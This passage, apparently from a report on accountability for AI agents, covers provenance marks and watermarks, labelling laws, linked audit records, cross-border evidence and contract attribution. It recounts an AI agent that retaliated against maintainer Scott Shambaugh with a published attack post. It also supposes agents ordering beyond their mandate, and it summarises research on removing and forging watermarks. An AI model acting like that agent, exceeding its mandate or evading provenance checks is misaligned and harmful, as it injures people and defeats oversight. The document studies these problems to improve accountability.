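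Two signals can also contradict each other. If a record describes a picture as a photograph but the watermark comes from an AI model, the supplier has good reason to investigate, though an attacker may have planted the contradiction. *Authenticated Contradictions* describes attacks that make new content match the watermark or fingerprint of someone else's content, so that a search returns the wrong record. A search result can therefore help an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the record belongs to the content.

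Some large developers already combine the methods. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), OpenAI adds both C2PA records and Google's SynthID watermark to supported images and offers a service for checking them. Google puts SynthID in the output of its own image models.

### How often the marks survive

Platforms have a poor record of preserving and showing this information. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial, and it put the notice in the video's description. In a larger test that year by the publication Indicator, platforms labelled about 30% of 516 posts of AI-generated content. Both tests measured what users could see, so a platform might have kept some of the records without showing them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists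 screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads among the things that strip records.

Watermarks survive ordinary editing better. Fernandez and colleagues at Meta reported in 2023 that their watermark, Stable Signature, let them identify the origin of more than 90% of images cropped to a tenth of their content. Developers' tests of their own watermarks tend to be favourable and rarely include several edits in a row. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* advises companies to test whether their marks survive routine cropping, compression and messaging.

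Attackers can often remove watermarks. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked seven image watermarks, and even the most resistant was detectable in at most 43% of the images afterwards. Attackers can also forge watermarks. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) showed that for one family of watermarks, an attacker needs only one marked image to put the same mark on another image.

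In a trade dispute, forging a watermark may matter more than removing one. If the buyer, a machine maker, sent a genuine photograph of rusty bearings, a dishonest seller could add an AI watermark to a copy and accuse the buyer of faking the damage. The buyer should keep the original file, with the camera's signed record if there is one.

For everyday copying, combining the methods helps considerably. Suppose that a record survives 30% of uploads and a watermark 80%. These numbers are invented. If the losses are independent, at least one of the two survives with a probability of

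1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86.

The losses are not independent if someone wants to hide the picture's origin, because that person will attack both.

### Plain text

A purchasing agent produces mostly text, such as enquiries, orders and replies to complaints. Text is harder to mark than images because it has no pixels to adjust and people often copy parts of it.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification added a way to put a record into plain text. The software encodes the record, which includes a hash of the text, as invisible Unicode characters. If the supplier copies the whole message into another program, these characters may be copied too. But a program that cleans up text will delete them, and anyone who retypes the message will leave them out. If someone corrects even a comma, the text no longer matches the hash. PDFs are more practical, since the record is part of the file and can identify the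 paragraphs that an AI wrote.

A text watermark works through the choice of words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word, and the model slightly prefers the green ones. A detector with the key counts them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text of T words should contain about T/2 green words. For a text with g green words, the detector calculates

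z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4),

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. Suppose that 75% of the words in watermarked text are green. A 400-word letter has 300 green words, so

z = (300 − 200) / √100 = 10,

which would practically never happen by chance. A 16-word message has 12, so

z = (12 − 8) / √4 = 2.

About one in 26 ordinary messages of that length has at least 12 green words, so a supplier that received 1,000 short messages from people would wrongly suspect about 38 of them.

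Orders are particularly hard to watermark because the agent can't choose another word for a part number, a price or a delivery address. If the supplier translates the agent's letter into Chinese for a factory, the translation replaces all the words and loses most of the pattern. Google has shown that text watermarks are practical on a large scale. In a 2024 test with about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, users rated watermarked and unmarked answers about equally. This result does not show that the watermark survives rewriting.

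Text watermarks can also mislead. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent less than $50 on queries to learn enough about several schemes to forge or remove their watermarks in more than 80% of attempts. Even a genuine watermark identifies at most the model's provider, which may have millions of customers.

For messages to a known counterparty, the agent should therefore sign each message with its instance's key. The recipient can store the signed original and produce it if someone later misquotes the agent. This doesn't help a stranger who finds an unsigned sentence on a website, where the best hope is that the operator kept a searchable copy in its logs.

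### Adding the agent's identifier and mandate

A C2PA record could lead from a picture back to the agent that made it. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that provenance claims can point to an agent's ID without being IDs themselves. Otsuka and colleagues go further and describe C2PA as a way to bind a specific agent's identity to its output. The standard fields don't quite support this, because they give the software's name and version, which are the same for every running copy of the same release.

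Since version 2.0, C2PA signatures have identified the product that creates the record, such as a camera or an image service, rather than the company that uses it. For identifying people and organisations, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers implementers to the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate standards group.

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) addresses this with a second signature inside the record. In its *Identity Assertion*, a named person or organisation signs a list of hashes of other assertions in the record. The machine maker could use this to endorse the picture, with a signature independent of the image software's. Large organisations can sign with an ordinary certificate, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions*. Individuals can use a service that confirms, for example, that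 they control a website or a social media account.

The checker again has to decide which issuers to trust. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can create one type of issuer identifier, so an attacker could assert any identity with a valid signature. The initiative's software therefore treats these issuers as untrusted unless the checker has put them on an approved list.

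The following table shows where the details from the agent's record could go.

| Detail | Place in the C2PA record | Standard meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent, release 4.2 | Software name and version | Yes |
| Image model | AI disclosure assertion, which can also give the degree of human oversight | Yes |
| US operator or machine maker | CAWG identity assertion | Yes, but from CAWG |
| Instance 7f3a91 | Custom field | No |
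| Mandate M-2081 | Custom field or custom assertion, with a hash of the mandate | No |

C2PA's current specification allows custom fields, which could hold an instance and a mandate. But general checking software cannot interpret these fields. It can confirm that nobody has altered "M-2081" since the signing, but not that the mandate exists, is still in force or covers pictures. The supplier would need additional software to apply the checks for delegation chains.

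The US operator can sign the details as its own assertions if it runs its own certified software. If the operator only sends a request to another company's image service, that service would probably treat the details as gathered assertions and not vouch for them.

CAWG is working on a more complete solution. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which hosts the group, describes plans for lasting identifiers that would let people trace authority through several agents, such as when a music producer's agent assigns harmonisation to one agent and mastering to another. The foundation's *Creator Assertions* page also lists a task force on the vLEI, the signed company identifier, which could connect a picture to a verified company. Neither effort has produced a finished standard for agents' mandates.

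Even if the standards allowed it, putting everything into the record would be unwise, because anyone might see the picture. C2PA lets software record the prompt behind an image, but warns that prompts may contain personal or sensitive data. The agent's prompt might include how many covers the machine maker needs and the most it will pay for each. Rivals could also recognise a mandate number that appeared in several pictures.

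The operator could instead give each picture a random content number and record privately which instance and mandate it belongs to. The supplier could quote the number in a complaint, and strangers would learn nothing from it. Mandate M-2081 covers parts and freight, so the private record would show which job led to the picture but not that the machine maker approved it. If the supplier wants proof of approval before it makes moulds for the cover, the machine maker should add its own identity assertion or confirm the drawing in writing.

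### Who must mark AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which put AI systems on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format, while deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, as SCL's *European Commission publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2025) summarises. The provider's duty covers text, images, audio and video, but exempts tools that only assist with standard editing.

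These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026) to meet the providers' marking duty (Reed Smith). Since then, older image generators have had to comply too.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version of a voluntary code on 10 June, and Reed Smith reports that the code is now formally recognised as adequate. According to Slaughter and May, the code uses "will" for mandatory measures, "encouraged" for recommended ones and "may" for optional ones. Companies that do not sign the code still have to comply with the EU AI Act.

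China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put a visible label on content that could mislead the public, and add metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. Platforms must check for this metadata when users post something. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require a C2PA-style signature. *Media Integrity and Authentication* would call unsigned metadata "non-secure provenance" because it is easy to edit. China partly compensates by banning people from maliciously deleting or forging the labels.

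California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties from January to August 2026. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users available provenance data and bars them from knowingly removing it where it is technically feasible to keep. These platform rules could preserve more C2PA records than any improvement to the format.

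India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let users create realistic synthetic audio or images must label this content and, where feasible, add permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether their posts are synthetic and take technical steps to check the answers.

| Law and starting date | Who must mark | What | How | When foreign providers are covered |
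|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50, 2 August 2026 | Providers, and deployers in some cases | Images, audio, video and text | Machine-readable marks from providers, visible labels from deployers | If they put the system on the EU market or its output is used there |
| China's labelling measures, 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users who post | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Visible labels and metadata | If they offer the service to the public in mainland China |
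| California's AI Transparency Act, 2 August 2026 | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Images, audio and video | Hidden disclosure, with a visible label as an option | If the public can use the system in California |
| India's intermediary rules, 20 February 2026 | Services for creating synthetic content, and large social media platforms | Realistic audio, images and video of people or events | Visible labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata | In practice, if they serve users in India |

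Pathak (2026), in *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, argues that complying with the EU, US, Chinese and Indian regimes at the same time is "mathematically impossible". The paper is mainly about liability, and its argument seems too strong when applied to labels. A provider can put a visible label, Chinese metadata, a C2PA record and a watermark on the same picture. This costs money and requires several detection tools, but no rule in the table prohibits what another requires. Pathak also describes India as a "statutory vacuum", but the paper is dated nine days before India issued its new rules.

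### From Germany to Singapore and China

The US operator offers its agent to a German customer, so it is probably a provider under the AI Act even though it has no office in the EU. The picture of the cover therefore needs a machine-readable mark. The operator can meet this requirement with the image service's C2PA record and watermark, as long as its own software does not remove them when it resizes the picture for the email.

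The machine maker is the deployer, so it must add a visible label if the picture counts as a deepfake. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes AI images that resemble existing objects and would falsely appear authentic. It is debatable whether this covers a realistic picture of a part that nobody has made yet. A caption such as "AI illustration, not a photograph" is easy to add and would also stop the supplier from assuming that a sample exists.

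California's law probably does not apply to the operator directly, since a purchasing agent for manufacturers is unlikely to have a million monthly users. It may apply to the company that supplies the image model, which must then require its licensees by contract to keep the hidden disclosure working. India's rules would matter only if the picture reached a service there and showed a person or an event, and this picture shows a bearing cover.

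Email usually delivers attachments unchanged, so the supplier in Singapore receives the picture with its record intact. Singapore appears to have no general duty to label AI images in business correspondence. The supplier's software confirms that the image service signed the record and finds the operator's content number. A designer then crops the picture in an old program. The crop cuts off the caption and the program drops the record, but the watermark probably survives.

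The distributor in China gets the cropped picture through a messaging app, which compresses it again. China's measures require the distributor to declare that the picture is AI-generated when posting it on the marketplace, but the distributor may not know that it is. The platform looks for the metadata that the Chinese rules prescribe and finds none. If the distributor declares that the picture is AI-generated, the platform has to add a notice that it may be. Otherwise, the platform can label it as suspected AI content only if it detects other signs, and it may have no tool that reads the American image service's watermark.

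A Chinese buyer who orders the cover and receives something different would therefore have trouble tracing the picture from the marketplace copy alone. But the distributor can name the supplier, and the supplier may still have the original email. Its attachment contains the signed record and the content number, which the US operator can look up if it has kept its logs.

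## Keeping records that let a harmed party trace the agent

A harmed party often lacks even a content number and may see only an account name or a network address. From that, it has to find someone who can stop the agent and someone who will answer for the damage. Stopping the agent is usually easier, because a website can suspend an account in minutes without knowing who controls it, while a claim for damages requires a name and an address.

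### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The agent had proposed a small speed improvement through its account, crabby-rathbun, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

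Shambaugh could read everything the agent published, but none of it led to a person. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he wrote a few days later that the agent was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed it, which he described as "zero traceability". By then, about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, and the news site Ars Technica had published and then withdrawn an article that attributed AI-invented quotes to him.

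Shambaugh asked for statistics on when the agent was active, and the GitHub log showed 59 hours of continuous activity, according to Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Nobody works for 59 hours without a break, so the agent was probably running by itself for much of that time. The log could not show who had started the agent or whether anyone had told it to write the post attacking him. Shambaugh thought a person might have ordered the attack, or the agent might have arrived at it from its "soul" document, a file describing its personality that both the operator and the agent could edit. Dated copies of that file and of the operator's instructions would have helped to settle which explanation was right.

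The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous, and called the project a social experiment. Longterm Wiki has a copy of Shambaugh's post about the operator's statement. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

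Shambaugh could not trace the agent, but the companies involved probably could. GitHub would normally have an email address and some network addresses for the account, and the model providers would have billing details. GitHub's terms allow software to use an account only if a person sets it up, gives a valid email address and takes responsibility for it. GitHub could forward an urgent complaint to that address without revealing it. The operator would remain unidentified but would have no excuse for not knowing about the harm.

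### Linking the records of several companies

Even if every company involved keeps good logs, someone has to work out which entries belong together. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The request passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

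In this design, the user, the agent and each outside service record their own part of the task. Of the four types of record, interaction records cover instructions and approvals, action records cover what the agent did at a service, delegation records cover grants of authority, and authorisation transition records cover changes in what the agent may do. All the records for one task share a trace number, and each also includes the number of the record that led to it. The agent passes these numbers on with its requests, either as extra lines in a web request or inside an access token.

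For the order of bearings, the records could look like this.

| Record | Type | Made by | Follows | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Interaction | Machine maker | None | 09:40: an employee asks for 400 bearings |
| R2 | Action | Supplier | R1 | 09:58: accepts the order from instance 7f3a91 |
| R3 | Delegation | US operator | R2 | 10:00: the instance lets the freight sub-agent make one booking of up to 1,000 euros |
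| R4 | Action | Carrier | R3 | 10:02: accepts a booking for 900 euros |
| R5 | Authorisation transition | Machine maker | R1 | 12:00: the finance officer cancels mandate M-2081 |

If the sub-agent booked space to the wrong port, the carrier would start with R4 and follow the links back to the US operator and the machine maker. R5 lets an investigator confirm that the mandate was in force at 10:02 but not at 13:00.

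Kühlewind and Birkholz do not trust the agent to report on itself. The carrier records each request it receives, so if the sub-agent reports one booking and the carrier has 40, an investigator can see the discrepancy. They also want an auditing service independent of the agent to sign and store the records. The September version of their draft adds a simpler option, in which each agent keeps its own store and sends copies to the other agent's store. This requires more trust in the operators, but the supplier would still have its own copy if the US operator later altered or deleted the original.

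A record can also include an attestation of which software was running. The attestation may be backed by secure hardware, which is strong evidence, or only by the agent's own signature. If hardware evidence is unavailable, the record can include that fact so an investigator knows how much weight to give the rest of the record.

### Receipts from a public log

An operator that signs its own records can still write a new version after a complaint and sign that. Registering each record in a public log that only allows additions makes this much harder. The log returns a receipt that proves the record was registered.

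A toy example shows how a receipt works. Suppose a log contains four records with the hashes 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the carrier's record is the third. The log combines two hashes a and b by dividing 3a + 5b by 97 and keeping the remainder:

10 and 20 give 33, 30 and 40 give 96, and then 33 and 96 give 94.

The log signs the final number, 94. The carrier's receipt contains this signed number and the two others needed to check the record, 40 and 33. Anyone with the carrier's record can combine its hash, 30, with 40 to get 96, and then combine 33 with 96 to get 94. If the carrier later edits the record so that its hash is 31, the same steps give 2 and then 12 instead of 94. A forger could easily make an altered record pass this check with the simple formula used here, but not with the hash functions that real logs use.

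The log needs only the hash, so the carrier can keep the record itself private. A dishonest log operator could still show different histories to different people. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore suggest registering important records with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

A receipt does not prove that the record is true, since an operator can register a false record at the outset. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the parties in every role collude. The design would have done little for Shambaugh by itself, because an operator who wanted to stay hidden had no reason to take part. GitHub would have had to require records from automated accounts or keep them itself.

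### The proposal at the IETF

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request for an IETF session to form a working group on the subject. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported it. They planned to reuse existing standards for tokens, attestation and logs, and to add a common format for the records. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

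Sweeney (2026), an engineer at cred.ninja, raised an objection on an IETF mailing list, asking for guidance on chains in which one step relies on cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Such steps are common, and an agent that posts through an ordinary website account may well depend on one.

The September draft presents the design as a general one for complex automated systems, with AI agents as the main use. In November, the IETF held an AUDIT session in San Francisco. The agenda ruled out presentations of technical solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group. As of early December, the IETF does not appear to have formed the group, and the draft remains a personal proposal by its two authors.

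### What each party should keep

Companies can keep useful records without waiting for a standard. The minimum is who the company verified, under which mandate the agent acted, which check the company ran, and when. For the freight booking, the carrier might write:

"At 10:02:14 on 7 December 2026, we accepted a 900-euro booking from the freight company's sub-agent, which was acting for instance 7f3a91 under mandate M-2081. All signatures were valid up to GLEIF. The revocation data was from 09:55."

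The record should include the time of the revocation data, to show whether the carrier could have known about a cancellation. It should also include a hash of the exact request.

How long to keep these records depends on how long people have to complain. German merchants must keep commercial letters, including orders, for six years, and Singapore generally allows six years to sue over a contract. Six years is a sensible minimum for the short record of a purchase. Full prompts and logs contain much more private information and usually matter only if someone complains soon. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, a minimum that would also be reasonable for a purchasing agent's logs.

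| Party | Minimum record | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and carrier | Hash of the request, verified names, instance, mandate, and the result and time of each check | Six years |
| US operator | Which customer, mandate and software version each instance had, and which sub-agents it used | Six years |
| US operator | Full prompts, actions and changes to standing instructions | Six months, or until any complaint is settled |
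| Machine maker | Signed mandates, approvals and cancellations | Six years |
| Website that lets agents post | A working contact for each automated account, and the times of its posts | The life of the account plus one year |

The website keeps records for an extra year because many US states have a one-year limit for defamation claims. Any party that receives a plausible complaint should keep the relevant records, even after their normal retention period has ended.

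The short records take up little space. If the operator handles 10,000 orders a day and each record takes two kilobytes, six years of records come to

10,000 × 2 kB × 365 × 6 = 43.8 million kB, or about 44 gigabytes,

which would fit on an ordinary phone.

### Records as surveillance

Someone who can trace every agent can also learn a lot about the people who use them. A shared trace number, like a shared agent identifier, could link one person's activities at different services, and Flanagan is particularly concerned about such links.

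Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that trace numbers can reveal how large a task is and who took part in it, and that people already use similar data from ordinary software to profile accounts and plan attacks. They propose replacing the chain of names with a meaningless number when a request leaves the company, and using different numbers for different services. Only the company, or an auditor with the right key, could connect the numbers. Even a log that contains only hashes still reveals that something happened at a certain time.

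These measures would make the records much safer, but the protection depends on who can obtain the connections missing from them. A government could order an operator to hand over everything, and an employee could look up a former partner. The operator should therefore record each search of its logs and require a second person to approve any search that reveals a customer's name. It should also delete full prompts on schedule so that nobody can steal them or demand them later.

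The privacy objection is strongest for individuals. A short record of a German company's order for bearings adds little to the supplier's invoice. A record of everything a person's agent read and asked would be far more intrusive, but the minimum record doesn't require it. If an individual's agent posts publicly, the website could keep a working contact and release it only on a lawful request. The operator in Shambaugh's case spread the agent's work over several providers so that none of them would see too much. That is a legitimate way to protect privacy, as long as a victim can still get a message to the person in charge.

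### Getting records from another country

A private claimant usually has to go through a civil court. In the United States, Shambaugh could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena ordering GitHub to produce evidence. Because the case would concern anonymous speech, many courts would first require evidence that the claim was sound and give the operator a chance to object. GitHub might then produce an email address and a network address, and Shambaugh would need further subpoenas to link these to a name. If the operator had used a false name and a service that hides network addresses, the search could end there.

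A federal law, Section 1782, also lets a party to a foreign court case, or to one it reasonably expects to begin, ask a US court for evidence from a person or company in the United States. The supplier in Singapore could use this law to request the cloud host's records of who ran an agent. The judge may refuse or narrow the request. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law does not cover private commercial arbitration abroad, so a supplier whose contract sends disputes to arbitration may be unable to use it.

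Even with a subpoena, the claimant may not get the content of users' messages, because US law generally bars email and messaging companies from giving it to private parties. The companies may disclose a customer's name. It is less clear how this law applies to a company that runs an AI agent.

Courts in England and Singapore can order a company involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. German courts can order a party to produce specific documents, but they do not allow the broad searches for evidence common in US cases. Germany also has a special procedure for finding out who wrote certain unlawful posts. The 1970 Hague Evidence Convention lets a court in one member country request evidence from another. Germany, Singapore and the United States are members, but requests can take months.

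The newer and faster systems are for criminal investigators. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-evidence rules have let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days and within eight hours in an emergency. The rules also cover providers outside the EU that serve customers in it. A suspect's lawyer can ask the authorities to issue an order, but a victim with a civil claim has no such right.

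The US CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American authorities can demand data a US provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. It also allows agreements that let another government send orders for data on serious crimes directly to US companies. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. A private company in Singapore cannot use the Act or these agreements to demand data.

The second protocol to the Budapest Convention, an international cybercrime treaty, would let criminal investigators ask a provider in another country for a customer's name, or a domain registrar for the owner of a domain. It opened for signature in May 2022 and takes effect once five countries ratify it. Serbia and Japan did so in 2023. Only parties to the convention can join, and Singapore was not one when the protocol opened.

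| Route | Who can use it | Help for a private claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil subpoena or disclosure order | Parties to a civil claim | Direct, but often slow and expensive |
| US Section 1782 | Parties to a foreign court case | Direct, if the evidence is in the United States |
| Hague Evidence Convention | Courts, usually at a party's request | Direct, but slow |
| EU e-evidence rules | Criminal authorities | None directly |
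| US CLOUD Act | Governments | None directly |
| Budapest Convention's second protocol | Criminal authorities in countries that have joined | None directly |

A victim can report a crime and hope that investigators use these powers. In Germany, the victim's lawyer can then ask to see the case file, which may contain the operator's name. But a wrong freight booking is not normally a crime, and police may give low priority to an insulting blog post.

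Data protection law adds further limits. If a US court orders a German hosting company to identify a customer, the order alone does not justify sending personal data out of the EU. The company needs another legal ground, such as the exception for data necessary to a legal claim, and should send no more than the claim requires. Because these rules protect people rather than companies, they are less of an obstacle to learning which company ran an agent. They can also help an individual victim, who may ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The organisation can withhold any parts whose disclosure would harm someone else's rights, and those parts may include the operator's name.

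These procedures take time, so retention periods matter. If a court takes four months to grant an order and the host deletes its logs after 30 days, the claimant gets nothing. As soon as the supplier discovers the harm, it should write to every company that may have records, identify the agent instance and the relevant times, and ask them to preserve the data. It can also make preservation and prompt disclosure a condition of accepting the agent's orders. A stranger like Shambaugh cannot set that condition because he has no contract.

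### Telling outsiders about an incident

The operator often learns of an incident before the people it affects. Suppose attackers hijack instance 7f3a91 and place four orders of 15,000 euros each with different suppliers. The operator's logs list all four orders. If the operator calls the suppliers within the hour, they can hold the goods. If it tells only the machine maker, some of the bearings may ship before the suppliers hear of the attack.

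Official guidance covers this poorly. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework recommends telling internal and external stakeholders about incidents, but its examples are customers affected by a data breach, business partners whose contracts require notice, and the police and regulators. A supplier that has no contract with the operator does not fit well into any of these groups. NIST's separate AI risk framework includes affected communities among those to inform, but it is voluntary and sets no deadline or method.

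The EU's binding rules leave a similar gap. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, but this rule does not require them to tell the person harmed. Data protection law requires organisations to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk, but an agent that publishes an attack on someone or orders unwanted goods may not have caused a data breach.

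Outsiders need notice more than customers do, because they cannot look at the agent's settings or call an account manager. As soon as an operator confirms an incident, it should therefore search its logs and contact everyone the agent dealt with while it was out of control. The message should identify the agent instance, list the relevant times and actions, state whether the agent has stopped, and name a person who can answer questions. It should also confirm that the operator is preserving the records.

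Operators who worry that an incident notice will read as an admission of fault can limit it to what happened and leave responsibility open. They should also sign the notice and send it to a contact they already have for the recipient, since a fraudster could otherwise use a fake one to cancel a genuine order.

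## Whether the principal is bound by what the agent agreed

Good records can prove that the machine maker's agent placed an order, but not that the machine maker has to pay for it. Suppose the agent orders 1,000 bearings from the supplier in Singapore at 48 euros each, for a total of 48,000 euros, although its mandate allows at most 20,000 euros per order. The supplier demands payment, and the machine maker replies that it never approved such a purchase.

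Software has no legal personality, so it cannot own money, owe a debt or be a party to a contract. The law must therefore attribute the agent's acts to a person or company. Courts and legislators mostly agree that this should be whoever uses the software. The law is much less settled on when that user can get out of an unwanted order placed by the software.

### Three legal texts on automated contracts

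The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute that the US Uniform Law Commission completed in 1999. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Any kind of evidence can prove this, including evidence that a security procedure worked, so a valid signature from the agent's key would be useful. The official comments treat software as a tool of its user. They also address the possibility that programs will act autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the rules to them.

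The Electronic Communications Convention (United Nations, 2005) covers contracts between businesses in different countries. Under article 12, a court may not reject a contract solely because no person reviewed each step that an automated system took. Article 14 lets a person who makes a typing error in another party's automated system withdraw the mistaken entry if the system gave no chance to correct it. The article protects only natural persons, so it might help an employee who types 4,000 instead of 400 into a supplier's web shop, but not a company whose AI agent chooses the wrong quantity.

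Neither text deals with a program that does something its user never wanted. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with an official guide, does. It covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as AI models often do. Article 7 attributes an action as follows:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure decides.
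2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law determines the consequences, such as whether anyone owes damages.

The guide identifies the user by who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and how the parties usually deal with each other. The US operator runs the purchasing agent, but the machine maker sets the budget and receives the bearings, so the order would probably count as the machine maker's.

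Under Article 8, however, the supplier may not rely on the order if the machine maker could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the machine maker did not expect it. The guide applies this rule to programming errors and third-party interference, so the rule could cover a hijacked agent. The parties can agree on a different rule. UNCITRAL made the article optional for states because a special rule might interfere with national law on mistakes.

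The machine maker may find the first condition harder to meet than it seems. The supplier could argue that a company sets a spending cap because it expects its agent to overspend sometimes. The machine maker could answer that it expected the cap to work. The guide does not allocate the burden of proof, so national law would determine who bears it.

| Text | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) | Every US state except New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures and records |
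| Electronic Communications Convention (2005) | Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Belize, Benin, Cameroon, Congo, Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Fiji, Honduras, Iran, Kiribati, Mongolia, Montenegro, Paraguay, Philippines, Russia, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand and Tuvalu |
| Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) | Apparently no state yet |

Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom have not joined the convention, according to UNCITRAL's status page. The September overview by UNCITRAL (2026) shows no enactment of the Model Law. The Model Law may spread indirectly. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer model statute meant to help Commonwealth countries, including Singapore, adopt UNCITRAL's recent work. For now, articles 7 and 8 of the Model Law show what a future law might look like, and a court in either country would decide the bearings case under older rules.

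### What courts have decided

Courts enforced automated contracts long before AI agents existed. In 2007 an English court held that insurers could be bound by policies that software had issued on terms the insurers had set in advance, even if they did not yet know about a particular policy. In a 2012 case about a computer-processed airline booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the declaration comes from the company that uses the computer, and that its meaning depends on how a human recipient could reasonably understand it.

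The leading case on programs that trade by mistake is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Offers on the exchange became scarce. The system then wrongly flagged two customers as at risk of being unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

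The best remaining offers came from B2C2. Boonen had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, so that the software could keep running if the exchange had too few offers to work from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, when the market value was

309 × 0.04 ≈ 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. Singapore law releases a mistaken party from a contract if the other side knew about that party's mistake over a term. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

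Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program until the contract was formed, and to anything that a person running the program learned in that time. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. They found that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the judges held that this was not a mistake about a term and was not enough to cancel the contracts at common law. B2C2 won its contract claim.

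The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. Any human trader who saw the prices would have recognised a fundamental mistake, and Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought this email came too late to matter. Mance thought that B2C2 should not keep the gain once it knew of the mistake, because the trades could easily be reversed without harming anyone else.

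The majority's rule covers deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A purchasing agent built on a language model may respond to the same request by ordering 400 bearings one day and 1,000 the next, and no programmer chose either number. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that might be said to "have a mind of its own". The rule could still work on the supplier's side if ordinary software accepts the agent's orders, since a court could ask what the employee who set up that software knew about spending limits.

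The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is better known but decides less about contracts. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

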